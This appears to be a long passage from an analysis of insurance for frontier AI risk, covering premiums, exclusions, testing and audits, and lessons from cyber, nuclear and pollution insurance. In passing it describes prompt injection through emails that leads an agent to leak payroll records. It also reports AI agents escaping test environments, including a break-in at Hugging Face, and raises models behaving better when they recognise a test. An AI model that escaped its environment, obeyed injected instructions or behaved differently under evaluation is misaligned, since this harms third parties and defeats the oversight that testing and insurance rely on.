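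Now suppose the developer improves its safeguards enough to halve the chance of a loss, and the insurer accepts this. Expected claims fall from $20 million to $10 million. How much the developer's premium falls depends on how the insurer calculates the loading.

| How the insurer sets the loading | Premium at 1% | Premium at 0.5% | Developer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum, low quote | $120 million | $110 million | $10 million |
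| Fixed sum, high quote | $200 million | $190 million | $10 million |
| Multiple of expected claims, low quote | $120 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Multiple of expected claims, high quote | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

With a fixed loading, halving the risk cuts the premium by only $10 million, or 5% to 8%. This saving equals the fall in expected claims, so the developer has the right incentive for the first $2 billion of harm. With a proportional loading, the developer saves six to ten times as much.

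The larger saving under a proportional loading can be useful if the harm goes far beyond the policy limit. For example, a start-up with almost no assets might be able to halve the danger of an accident by spending $15 million a year on a precaution. If the accident would do $20 billion of damage, the precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, and the start-up would buy it under a proportional loading but not a fixed one. If the accident would do only $2 billion of damage, the proportional loading would lead the start-up to spend $15 million a year to prevent $10 million of expected harm.

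Much of the loading would probably be roughly fixed, because an insurer that sold only this policy would need about $2 billion available to be sure of paying, whether the chance of a loss was 1% or 0.5%. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would have to pay them $100 million a year, the whole loading in the low quote. A large insurer can also use the same capital to back hurricane and shipping policies, so it would need less for each.

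Trout and colleagues, like Weil, want companies to pay lower premiums if they open their systems to examination. In the example, a developer that persuaded its insurer to cut a $180 million loading by a tenth would save $18 million, which is more than it would save by halving the actual danger if the loading were fixed. An insurer that gave larger discounts for reassurance than for safety would encourage developers to spend their money on reassurance.

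### Exclusions and conditions

Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and war-like acts, so neither the grid attack nor the safeguards against it would affect the premium. His proposed mandate would therefore forbid policies from excluding infrastructure failures and several other kinds of catastrophe. Meanwhile, insurers are adding AI exclusions to ordinary business policies.

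An insurer that can't work out how much a precaution is worth can still refuse to sell cover without it. Cyber insurers often require customers to use a second form of identification when they log in. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read.

Trout and colleagues describe a rule that would suit such a condition. An agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with the outside world or making important changes. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and has access to payroll records should not be able to send messages, because an instruction hidden in an email could make it send out the records.

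Policy conditions are easier to enforce than a finely adjusted premium, but they work more like regulation. A developer gains nothing by doing better than a condition requires, and the insurer has to know which precaution to ask for. Conditions also go out of date. If a developer replaces its model halfway through the year, a condition written for the old model may not cover the new one's main dangers.

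### What tests, audits and incident reports can show

An insurer can use test results instead of past claims to set a premium when a failure is common enough for testers to observe. Suppose a customer-service agent handles a million conversations a year and makes a false promise in one of every 10,000 realistic test conversations. If each false promise costs $500, the expected claims are $50,000 a year. A new version that makes half as many mistakes would reduce expected claims to $25,000, and the insurer could lower the premium before any customer used it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test scores in this way.

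Tests can also reveal differences between developers that look similar from outside. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from different companies' models of similar ability, the results varied greatly. Trout and colleagues attribute the differences largely to the companies' safeguards. This is some of the best evidence that an insurer could set each developer's premium according to its own risk, at least for harms that a tester can produce on demand.

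Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, let an underwriter compare many models quickly, but they show little about how a particular system will behave in use. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system do something harmful. In chaos testing, they break one part of a system, for example by feeding false data to one agent in a team, and see whether the rest of the system contains the damage.

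For the grid attack, red-teaming could give the underwriter a better estimate than the guessed 5% chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If skilled testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the underwriter can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. That estimate applies only to attackers like the testers, and the tests can't be used to predict how many people will try or what a court will decide.

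Testing is much less informative about failures that are rare but happen without an attacker. To be 95% confident that an agent does something disastrous less than once in 10 million runs, testers would need about 30 million runs without a disaster. If customers then ran the agent a billion times a year, there could still be 100 disasters a year. The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use, which they would not be if the model could recognise a test and behave better in it, or if nobody had thought to include the dangerous situation.

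Audits can establish whether a developer has the safeguards it describes. An auditor can check who can copy the model, whether staff can shut down an agent quickly, and whether the person responsible for safety has the power to delay a release. Audits are more reliable than questionnaires, which companies often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. But there have been too few AI catastrophes to show how much any of these safeguards reduces the chance of one.

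Incident reports can supply some of the evidence missing from insurance claims. The agents that escaped from their test environments caused no reported damage, so claims records would probably contain little about them. But these escapes are very informative for a causal model, because they show that the first steps towards a serious accident have already happened at three developers. An underwriter who had put the chance of an escape at one in a thousand would have to raise that estimate.

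Developers may be slower to report incidents if doing so raises their premiums. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents, and that the US standards agency run a voluntary, anonymised database for other incidents, modelled on NASA's aviation database. An anonymous report can improve an insurer's estimate for the whole industry, but the insurer can't use it to raise the responsible company's premium.

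### What underwriters use in 2026

Most insurers do not yet price AI separately. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026 was in ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Nearly half of the surveyed members of an association in the Lloyd's insurance market in London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. These businesses may not be customers of the insurers surveyed, but the gap suggests that many underwriters aren't asking customers how they manage AI risk.

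A few specialists sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. Leung and colleagues list limits of $50 million for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla. AIUC links its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, the safety framework that Fortune (2025) described as central to its approach. Other specialists draw on public catalogues of AI security threats. The German insurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. It charges by volume of use, caps the payout on each guarantee, and requires regular reports.

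AIUC and Armilla are managing general agents, firms that select and price risks on behalf of insurers, which usually pay most or all of the claims. This complicates the argument that an insurer will judge risk carefully because its own money is at stake. AIUC also sells certification, so it has a commercial reason to treat its own standard as good evidence of safety. AIUC would still benefit from strict audits if the insurers behind it watched its results and could withdraw their money.

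Nobody can yet check whether these methods predict losses. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any of the specialist products. A companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, compared the threats that insurers publicly claim to cover with 3,054 reported AI incidents and found little relation between them. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, although the incident records contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Insurers may have good reasons for this mismatch, since a rare harm can be profitable to insure, but it does not suggest that they use incident data to decide what to cover.

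These products are also mainly for companies that build on or use frontier models. Trout, Dattani and Kvist acknowledge that sophisticated risk models for frontier systems are still missing in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece promoting AIUC's approach. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) say that losses caused by AI agents in general are not yet clearly assigned or priced.

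Trout and colleagues hope that insurers will eventually monitor customers continuously, using data from the companies that supply the models. If a shop uses an AI agent, its insurer could learn from the agent's developer how heavily the shop uses it and which safeguards the shop has switched on. But an insurer covering the developer would get this data from the company whose risk it was judging, so it would need its own inspectors or an outside auditor with access to the developer's systems.

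## Whether premiums have tracked hazard in other industries

Insurers have too few AI claims to check their prices against, but they have covered other hazards that were new at the time. That record bears on whether premiums, on average, matched claims plus a reasonable loading and, separately, on whether safer firms paid less than riskier firms of the same size.

An insurer can charge the right amount on average without giving its customers a reason to be careful. Suppose it covers two hospitals, and expects $20,000 a year in claims from the careful one and $180,000 from the careless one. If it charges each of them $200,000, its loss ratio is 50% and it does well. Charging them $40,000 and $360,000 instead would produce the same loss ratio, but the careless hospital could then save $320,000 a year by becoming as careful as the other.

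Trout writes that insurers usually aim for a loss ratio of 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests that they charged too much.

### Cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security precautions worked and charge less to companies that took them, as they had with sprinklers and smoke detectors.

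Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that cyber insurance premiums never came to track how secure customers are. Insurers assess customers mainly through long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses a second form of identification for logins, and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Because insurers struggle to tell good security from bad, most set premiums by the customer's revenue and industry, so a company that spends more on security pays about the same premium as before.

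Competition makes the problem worse. Brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light, and an insurer that insists on a proper inspection risks losing the customer (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). Insurers also lack good evidence about which precautions work. After a breach, the lawyers they supply sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place.

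Trout mainly addresses the average price of insurance. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread through computers around the world and cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. But the loss ratio for US cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%, lower than in previous years. Trout concludes that insurers had priced in major incidents of this kind.

By Trout's own yardstick, a loss ratio of 32.4% means insurers charged too much. We also probably cannot learn much about NotPetya from this figure. Domestic insurers wrote only about $2.3 billion of cyber premiums in 2019, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. If the market was no larger in 2017, a ratio of 32.4% corresponds to less than $0.75 billion of claims, so most of the $3 billion must have fallen on other kinds of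 policy, on insurers abroad or on later years. The drug company Merck did not settle with its insurers over a $1.4 billion NotPetya claim until about the start of 2024.

The later figures are better evidence for Trout. The average loss ratio for the 20 largest insurers was 44.6% in 2019 and 66.9% in 2020, according to NAIC's *Cyber Supplement 2020 Report*. The American Academy of Actuaries puts the market's average at 40% to 50% for 2022 to 2024. That average reached 53% in 2025 after a long run of price cuts (Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026)). Even in the worst of these years, US insurers as a group collected considerably more than they paid out, although one of the top 20 had a loss ratio of 114.1% in 2020.

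Profitable insurers may also be excluding the most dangerous part of the risk. Many cyber policies don't cover attacks by foreign states or attacks on critical infrastructure, and Trout acknowledges that such exclusions help explain the profits. NotPetya cost the world about $10 billion, and insurers bore less than a third of that across all kinds of policy.

### What caused the losses of 2020 and 2021

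Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, spread much faster in 2019 and 2020 than insurers had expected. Losses jumped, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff regard the jump in losses as proof of how little insurers understood the risk.

Trout blames the pandemic, when companies sent staff to work from home before their security teams were ready and criminals exploited people's fear by faking official health advice. On this account, cyber insurers had priced cyber attacks well enough but had not foreseen how a pandemic would affect them.

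The timing fits neither explanation perfectly. The US average was still normal in 2019 and jumped in 2020, which favours Trout's explanation. But Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projected that claims and legal costs on cyber policies at Lloyd's would rise from 37% of premiums for policies sold in 2015 to 129% for policies sold in 2019. The 2019 policies were sold before the pandemic, although many ran into 2020.

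If insurers sold one-year policies evenly through 2019, about a third of the coverage fell after mid-March 2020. The pandemic could explain the whole rise only if the loss ratio in that third exceeded 300%. It seems more likely that ransomware was already getting worse before the pandemic added to it.

Whatever the cause, insurers corrected their prices quickly. NAIC's figures imply that the average premium per policy at domestic insurers rose from about $690 in 2020 to $1,290 in 2021 and $1,860 in 2022, though the mix of policies may also have changed. These insurers receive tens of thousands of claims a year, far more than an insurer of a few AI developers would.

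### Whether careful companies pay less for cyber cover

Trout accepts that a good average loss ratio is weak evidence that each customer pays the right price, and relies instead on recent changes in how cyber insurers work. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, helped by cloud companies that already hold much of the relevant data. They have also agreed on some precautions that every customer must take, such as running software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack.

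These are real improvements, and the required precautions probably prevent some breaches. But a precaution that every customer must take can't explain why some customers pay more than others, and Trout gives no figures for how much a good scan lowers a premium. NAIC says only that underwriters look favourably on companies that invest in security. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that in about 20 years the cyber market never developed the means of verification that would let underwriters "discipline risk rather than merely price it". On the evidence so far, cyber insurers have set average premiums well but have done poorly at charging careful customers less.

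Trout falls back on the argument that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity, because they rise as a developer grows. Their effect depends on their size relative to the developer's sales. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue pays $200 million a year for a $2 billion policy, the top of the range that insurers suggested to Trout. If the premium rises in proportion to revenue, every extra $100 of sales costs the developer another $1, which would hardly slow a company racing for market share.

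Trout also expects crude premiums to give the industry as a whole a reason to show that its technology is safe. Each company has a weaker reason to do so. If five developers of equal size pay premiums based on the industry's average risk, a developer that makes its models safer gets only a fifth of the saving, and its competitors get the rest.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers come much closer to doing what supporters of AI insurance want. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of nuclear liability insurance in the United States, according to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. It sells the first layer of cover required under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and its nuclear engineers inspect the plants. Its *Engineering for Safety* lists setting premiums among the purposes of these inspections, along with recommending ways to make accidents less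 likely and less harmful.

The inspectors' findings go into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's reports on each plant and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's monitoring body. This is some of the best evidence from any industry that insurers covering a rare catastrophe can distinguish well-run sites from badly run ones and charge them accordingly.

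The correlation does not show how large the surcharges are, or whether plant owners changed anything because of them. Older figures suggest that other factors mattered more to the premium. In a 1981 study for the NRC, *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues report that liability premiums for $160 million of cover ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 a year per reactor. Most of the difference came from the reactor's size and from how many people and how much property were nearby. The owner of a plant close to a city therefore paid more than an equally careful owner elsewhere. That pricing is sensible because an accident near a city would do more harm, but it does not reward owners for being careful.

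The premiums were also small compared with what an owner would lose if the reactor stopped. A separate policy covering replacement electricity during a long shutdown paid about $2 million a week at its full rate. The average liability premium was $380,000, less than a day and a half of that payment, so even a surcharge that doubled the premium would have cost the owner less than losing two days of power.

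Insurers may have had more influence through the threat to withdraw coverage. A plant owner refused by the pool would have had nowhere else to buy the insurance that the law requires. Trout gives insurers much of the credit for a fall of more than 90% in critical safety incidents at US plants. But regulators and the industry's own institute were inspecting the same plants, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

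### One accident in 400 reactor-years

One claim is that nuclear insurers estimated the danger better than the government did. The Reactor Safety Study, an official report from 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Chernick and colleagues inferred from insurance premiums that insurers were assuming a chance of about 1 in 400.

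They worked backwards from premiums to estimate the chance of a major accident. For liability cover, they started with the average premium of $380,000 and took off 30% for expenses and 1% for small claims, which left about $263,000 for large claims. They assumed that a major accident would cost the insurers between $73 million and $93 million. Dividing $263,000 by those amounts gives a chance of between 1 in 350 and 1 in 280. They then adjusted for the interest that insurers earned on premiums and for refunds to customers, and did similar calculations for property insurance. Their overall estimate was about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

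This method assumes that almost all of the premium, apart from expenses, covers expected claims. If insurers had added a large margin for uncertainty, they might have believed that accidents were much rarer than the method implies. Chernick and colleagues saw no obvious reason for a large margin, because even a total loss would have cost the insurers they examined only about 4% of a year's profits, but they admitted that they could not measure the margin.

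In the earlier example, expected claims made up only 10% to 17% of the quoted AI premiums. If nuclear insurers had priced as cautiously, the implied chance of an accident would fall from 1 in 400 to between 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 2,800, which is still at least seven times the official figure of 1 in 20,000. To match the official figure, insurers would have had to charge more than 50 times their expected claims, so loading alone does not plausibly explain the gap.

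Part of the gap may come from comparing different events. The official study was about core meltdowns, and predicted that most would do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. Insurers had to worry about any accident that led to large claims. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released little radiation outside the plant, but it still led to a $25 million settlement.

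Three Mile Island is also the main reason to doubt that the insurers' figure of 1 in 400 shows foresight. Chernick and colleagues used premiums for 1981, two years after the accident. By then, US light-water reactors (the standard commercial type) had run for 517 reactor-years, or 416 counting only the larger ones, with one accident bad enough to close a reactor permanently. Insurers could have reached a figure close to theirs by dividing that one accident by either number of reactor-years.

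A better test is what insurers charged before the accident. Trout says their pricing was remarkably accurate at least as early as the 1970s. Chernick and colleagues mention a 1973 estimate of 1 in 1,700, also inferred from liability premiums, but they did not trust its method, which looked only at the price of the last $1 million of cover. If we accept the estimate, insurers were about four times too optimistic compared with the later figure, but still much closer to it than the official study published two years afterwards. A large loading would weaken this result. If expected claims were only 10% to 17% of the 1973 premium, the implied chance would be between about 1 in 5,900 and 1 in 9,900, which is within the official study's margin of error.

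Property insurers do not seem to have charged too much before 1979 either. Their pool collected $242 million in premiums from 1957 to 1979, not counting interest, and Three Mile Island alone cost it $300 million.

Even so, the official estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year is hard to defend. At that rate, the chance of even one such accident in 517 reactor-years would have been only about 2.5%. A 1992 review of actual incidents, published by the NRC and cited by Trout, also found that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth. The insurers' estimate was therefore more accurate than the government's, but they may have reached it only after an accident.

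### Terrorism and pandemics

Before September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies and charged nothing extra for it. They continued this practice even after several attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, more than any earlier event had cost insurers.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. This was more than the danger had risen, because the old price was much too low and the new one reflected fear and a shortage of capital as well as hazard. Insurers now buy computer models of terrorist attacks. Trout finds evidence that they charge different industries different amounts, but no sign in that evidence that a company with better security pays less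 than its neighbour.

Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well. They had studied past epidemics for years, and some regulators required them to hold capital in case of another one. Insurers that sold cover for business interruption, which replaces a company's income while it can't operate, had not foreseen months of lockdowns and took heavy losses.

Trout concludes from cases like these that insurers price the dangers they have thought of much better than the ones they have overlooked. The contrast between life insurers and business-interruption insurers fits this view well, and so does how quickly insurers began to model terrorism after 2001.

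But it is easy to sort the cases after the fact. Insurers in 2000 knew that terrorists blew up buildings, and had paid for some of the damage, but they didn't foresee how large an attack could be. If that counts as a danger they hadn't thought of, almost any badly priced risk could count as one. Many business-interruption insurers had considered pandemics and believed their policies excluded them. Courts decided otherwise, so some of those losses came from badly written contracts.

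Ransomware is a harder case for Trout, because insurers knew about it and sold cover against it, yet the losses still surprised them. The pandemic's role is disputed. If lockdowns caused the losses, Trout can count them as an unforeseen side effect, but if ransomware was already growing faster than premiums, insurers underpriced a danger they had recognised. The Lloyd's figures suggest that this underpricing explains at least part of the losses.

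Recognising a danger can also lead insurers to stop covering it. The Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, was widely publicised in the 1990s. Insurers excluded it from policies and pressed customers to fix their systems. The pressure was useful, but premiums don't reflect harms that policies exclude. Trout expects insurers to respond to catastrophic AI risk in the same way unless governments intervene.

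Trout points out that governments and financial markets did not foresee September 11 or the lockdowns either. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a regulator would have done better, but it doesn't make the premiums more accurate.

### Pollution

Pollution insurance offers a more direct test of whether charging by risk changes what companies do. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. During that time, one state closed its public fund for cleaning up leaks, and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Such state funds rarely charge by risk, but the private insurers did, which gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak.

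In this case, safer firms paid less for insurance, and owners responded to the price. The number of leaks fell by more than 20%. Over eight years, the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks and saved over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental damage.

The study compares private insurance with a public fund, so it can't show whether insured owners were more careful than uninsured owners would have been. Trout groups it with studies of catastrophic pollution, but it covered thousands of leaks that cost only about $130,000 on average. An insurer with that many claims can learn which tanks are likely to leak, and can check a tank's condition before setting the premium. Insuring tanks is therefore more like insuring cars than insuring nuclear reactors.

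Studies of Chinese pollution insurance are less encouraging. Trout cites *New Evidence of Moral Hazard* (Chen and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that insurance can make companies less careful about frequent, minor pollution. He cites Shi and colleagues (2023) as evidence that pollution liability insurance brings at best a weak improvement in emissions. One possible reason is that a factory's everyday emissions seldom lead to a claim, so its insurer has little to gain from reducing them.

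A badly designed scheme can also remove the incentive to reduce risk entirely. The US fund that pays for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so it has the same flaw Shavell found in taxing tankers by their cargo. Trout expects funds like this to produce the worst moral hazard, and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation.

### How frontier AI compares

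Frontier AI resembles cyber security in how fast it changes and how much companies can hide. Schwarcz and Wolff add that tracing a loss to its cause is harder with AI. If a criminal uses a model to find a weakness in a company's software and write code to exploit it, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. The insurer would then record the claim as an ordinary cyber attack, and the model's developer would pay no more for its insurance.

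Insurers of frontier AI would have far fewer customers than cyber insurers, however, and each could pay much more. The average US cyber premium in 2024 was about $1,600, which is too little to pay for a serious inspection, and this is the main reason cyber insurers fell back on questionnaires. That reason may not apply to a frontier developer paying $120 million a year, which would cover a large team of engineers, as long as insurers don't compete by offering lighter inspections.

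In this respect frontier AI is more like nuclear power, where a single pool inspects a small number of sites and has no competitor to undercut it. Trout also notes that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a reactor. But a reactor changes little over decades, so an inspector's findings remain useful for years, and an AI developer may replace its main model several times in that time. Nuclear insurers can also compare their ratings with those of a federal regulator and an industry institute that have inspected plants for decades, while AI insurers have nothing comparable.

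Most cover for AI agents still comes with ordinary policies at no extra charge, as terrorism cover did before 2001. People have discussed AI catastrophes far more than they had discussed an attack on the scale of September 11 before it happened, so insurers must know of the danger. That may not lead them to charge for it, since they also knew about terrorism when they were covering it for free.

The fuel-tank result is most relevant to precautions that an inspector can see. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. They take this as a sign of how hard AI is to secure. It also suggests that some companies are leaving out basic precautions. An insurer could check for these and charge more when they are missing, as it would for a rusty tank.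 Nobody has a similar checklist for whether a new model will try to escape its developer's control.

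## How much catastrophe insurers can carry

Even an insurer that rated every developer correctly would have to limit how much it promised to pay. An insurer pays claims from premiums in an average year but has to draw on its capital in a bad one. The capital it needs depends largely on how many claims could arrive at once.

### Independent and linked losses

Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each business has a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the businesses' losses are independent, more than 20 will claim in fewer than one year in 500, so $200 million is almost always enough. Premiums provide half of that, and the insurer needs capital for the other $100 million.

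Now suppose all 1,000 businesses run on the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault that has a 1% chance each year of hitting all of them. Expected claims are still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion about once a century, so it needs $9.9 billion of capital.

An insurer with a few large customers also needs a lot of capital, even if their accidents are unrelated. Five developers with $2 billion policies, each with a 1% chance of a total loss in a given year, have the same expected claims, $100 million a year. Two of them would claim in the same year only about once in a thousand years, but a single claim costs $2 billion. The premiums below assume that investors want a 5% annual return on their capital, and leave out the insurer's other expenses.

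| What the insurer covers | Expected claims | Capital needed | Total premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated businesses | $100 million | $100 million | $105 million |
| Five unrelated developers | $100 million | $1.9 billion | $195 million |
| 1,000 businesses that share a model | $100 million | $9.9 billion | $595 million |

The businesses that share a model pay premiums more than five times as high as the unrelated ones for the same expected claims. No business sharing the model could lower its premium much by being careful, because the danger comes from the model.

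Real faults would rarely hit every customer, because businesses use different versions of a model for different jobs and a developer can withdraw a bad update. But a fault that hit one customer in ten would still cost $1 billion, five times what the insurer of unrelated businesses needed for a very bad year.

Insurers normally pass part of their largest risks to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers and spread losses across countries and industries. Spreading losses works for hurricanes, because a storm in Florida doesn't damage factories in Japan, but it works less well for an AI model that companies in both places use. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Leung and colleagues, who compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, single out dependence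 on a few models as the clearest new problem for insurers.

For years, cyber insurers have faced losses that hit many companies at once, and they have managed them partly by excluding some of the worst ones. NotPetya spread from company to company, and in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 one software failure caused losses at many businesses. Gregory Allen cites that outage in his CSIS paper, but argues that cyber losses were easier to spread across policyholders than AI losses would be, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically reach others with the same software. These cases make the contrast weaker than he suggests.

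### The size of the industry

The largest liability policies Trout found on the market cover airlines and nuclear operators, and each reaches the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several large policies, but he estimates that no company could combine more than $20 billion in coverage.

US property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. Surplus is what an insurer owns beyond what it owes, and it already backs policies on the country's houses, cars and factories. Trout estimates from yearly premiums of about $0.9 trillion that these insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover, or roughly $27 to $41 for every dollar of surplus. They can promise this much only because most of their customers will never claim in the same year.

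| Amount | Size | Compared with US surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Largest limit from a specialist AI insurer | $50 million | 0.005% |
| Insured losses from NotPetya | $3 billion | 0.3% |
| Total losses from NotPetya | $10 billion | 0.9% |
| Most cover one company could combine | $20 billion | 1.8% |
| Insured losses from September 11 | $32.5 billion | 3% |
| Estimated US cost of COVID-19 | $16 trillion | 14.5 times |

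If an AI system caused another pandemic as costly as COVID-19, and a court held the developer liable for all of it, the combined surplus of every US property and casualty insurer would pay for about 7% of the harm. That would leave nothing to pay other claims, such as those for house fires. The $1.75 trillion developer in the earlier example is worth more than this combined surplus.

Insurers would stop selling cover for any one danger well before it put their whole surplus at risk. The September 11 attacks cost them the equivalent of about 3% of today's surplus, a larger share of what they had then, and the loss led them to exclude terrorism or charge far more to cover it.

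Under the $2 billion minimum that Trout proposes, five developers would need $10 billion of cover between them. That is less than 1% of US insurers' surplus, and foreign insurers could carry some of it. Yet based on what insurers told him, Trout expects a ceiling of about $500 million, a fraction of what airlines can buy. The same industry insures both airlines and AI developers, so a shortage of money can't fully explain the difference.

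### Exclusions and silence in 2026

Insurers have also begun to remove AI from the policies that ordinary businesses buy. More than 60 groups of US property and casualty insurers have filed for permission to exclude AI, according to CSIS, and in April 2026 The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Most of the filings use three standard exclusions, available since January 2026, from Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for much of the US industry.

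The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer slips on a shop's wet floor and sues, alleging that the shop used AI to schedule its cleaners, the insurer could refuse to pay even if the allegation is false.

An insurer with permission to exclude AI may choose not to. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it. In June, Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* reported that a softening market for liability cover was making insurers reluctant to exclude AI, presumably because their customers could go elsewhere. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. But by November, exclusions were spreading through policies for general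 liability and professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

A business can be insured against an AI risk even if most of its policies exclude it, because only one policy needs to pay for a given loss. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count makes insurers' retreat from AI risk look more complete than it is. For example, a business whose employment policy covers a biased hiring tool doesn't need its cyber policy to cover it too.

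A policy that doesn't mention AI may well pay for harm that AI causes. Trout reported in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen until then, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. But neither the insurer nor the customer can be sure of coverage before a claim. For example, a cyber policy might cover unauthorised access to a computer system. If a criminal hides an instruction in an email and the company's own AI agent obeys it, the insurer could argue that the agent's access was authorised.

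When OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised them to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue agent does.

Policies that don't mention AI also make it hard for insurers to know how much AI risk they already cover. An insurer with 10,000 such policies can't tell how many of those businesses depend on the same model, so it may already be more exposed to that model than it would knowingly accept.

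The specialists' limits of $25 million to $50 million make sense if an insurer fears that one fault could hit all its customers. An insurer that can afford to lose $1 billion to a single model can sell 20 policies of $50 million or 1,000 policies of $1 million. More insurers have entered this market during 2026. Testudo began selling cover for lawsuits over generative AI in January, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June. Small businesses still have little choice. An AI add-on to AXA XL's cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

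### What frontier developers can buy

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors came to $1.5 billion, five times as much. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement.

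Developers also use contracts to leave risk with their customers. Under OpenAI's standard business terms, its total liability to a customer can't exceed what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. A company that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million to a faulty agent could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The company or its own insurer would bear the other $4.8 million, and OpenAI's premium wouldn't reflect it. Several developers make an exception for copyright claims, which they promise to pay for their customers. The cap doesn't bind third parties, who never signed the contract, so mandatory insurance for harm to them would still cover losses that customers have no reason to bargain over.

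OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. Anthropic has also reportedly considered using investors' money to pay future settlements. Neither approach brings in an outsider who would lose money if the developer were careless. If a developer with $50 billion moves $1 billion of it into a captive, it still has $50 billion to lose. A captive can buy reinsurance, but the reinsurer would face the same linked losses as any other insurer.

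In the October 2026 prospectus for its first public share offering, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It doubted whether its insurance would be enough for the scale of harm that AI incidents could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that the losses could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

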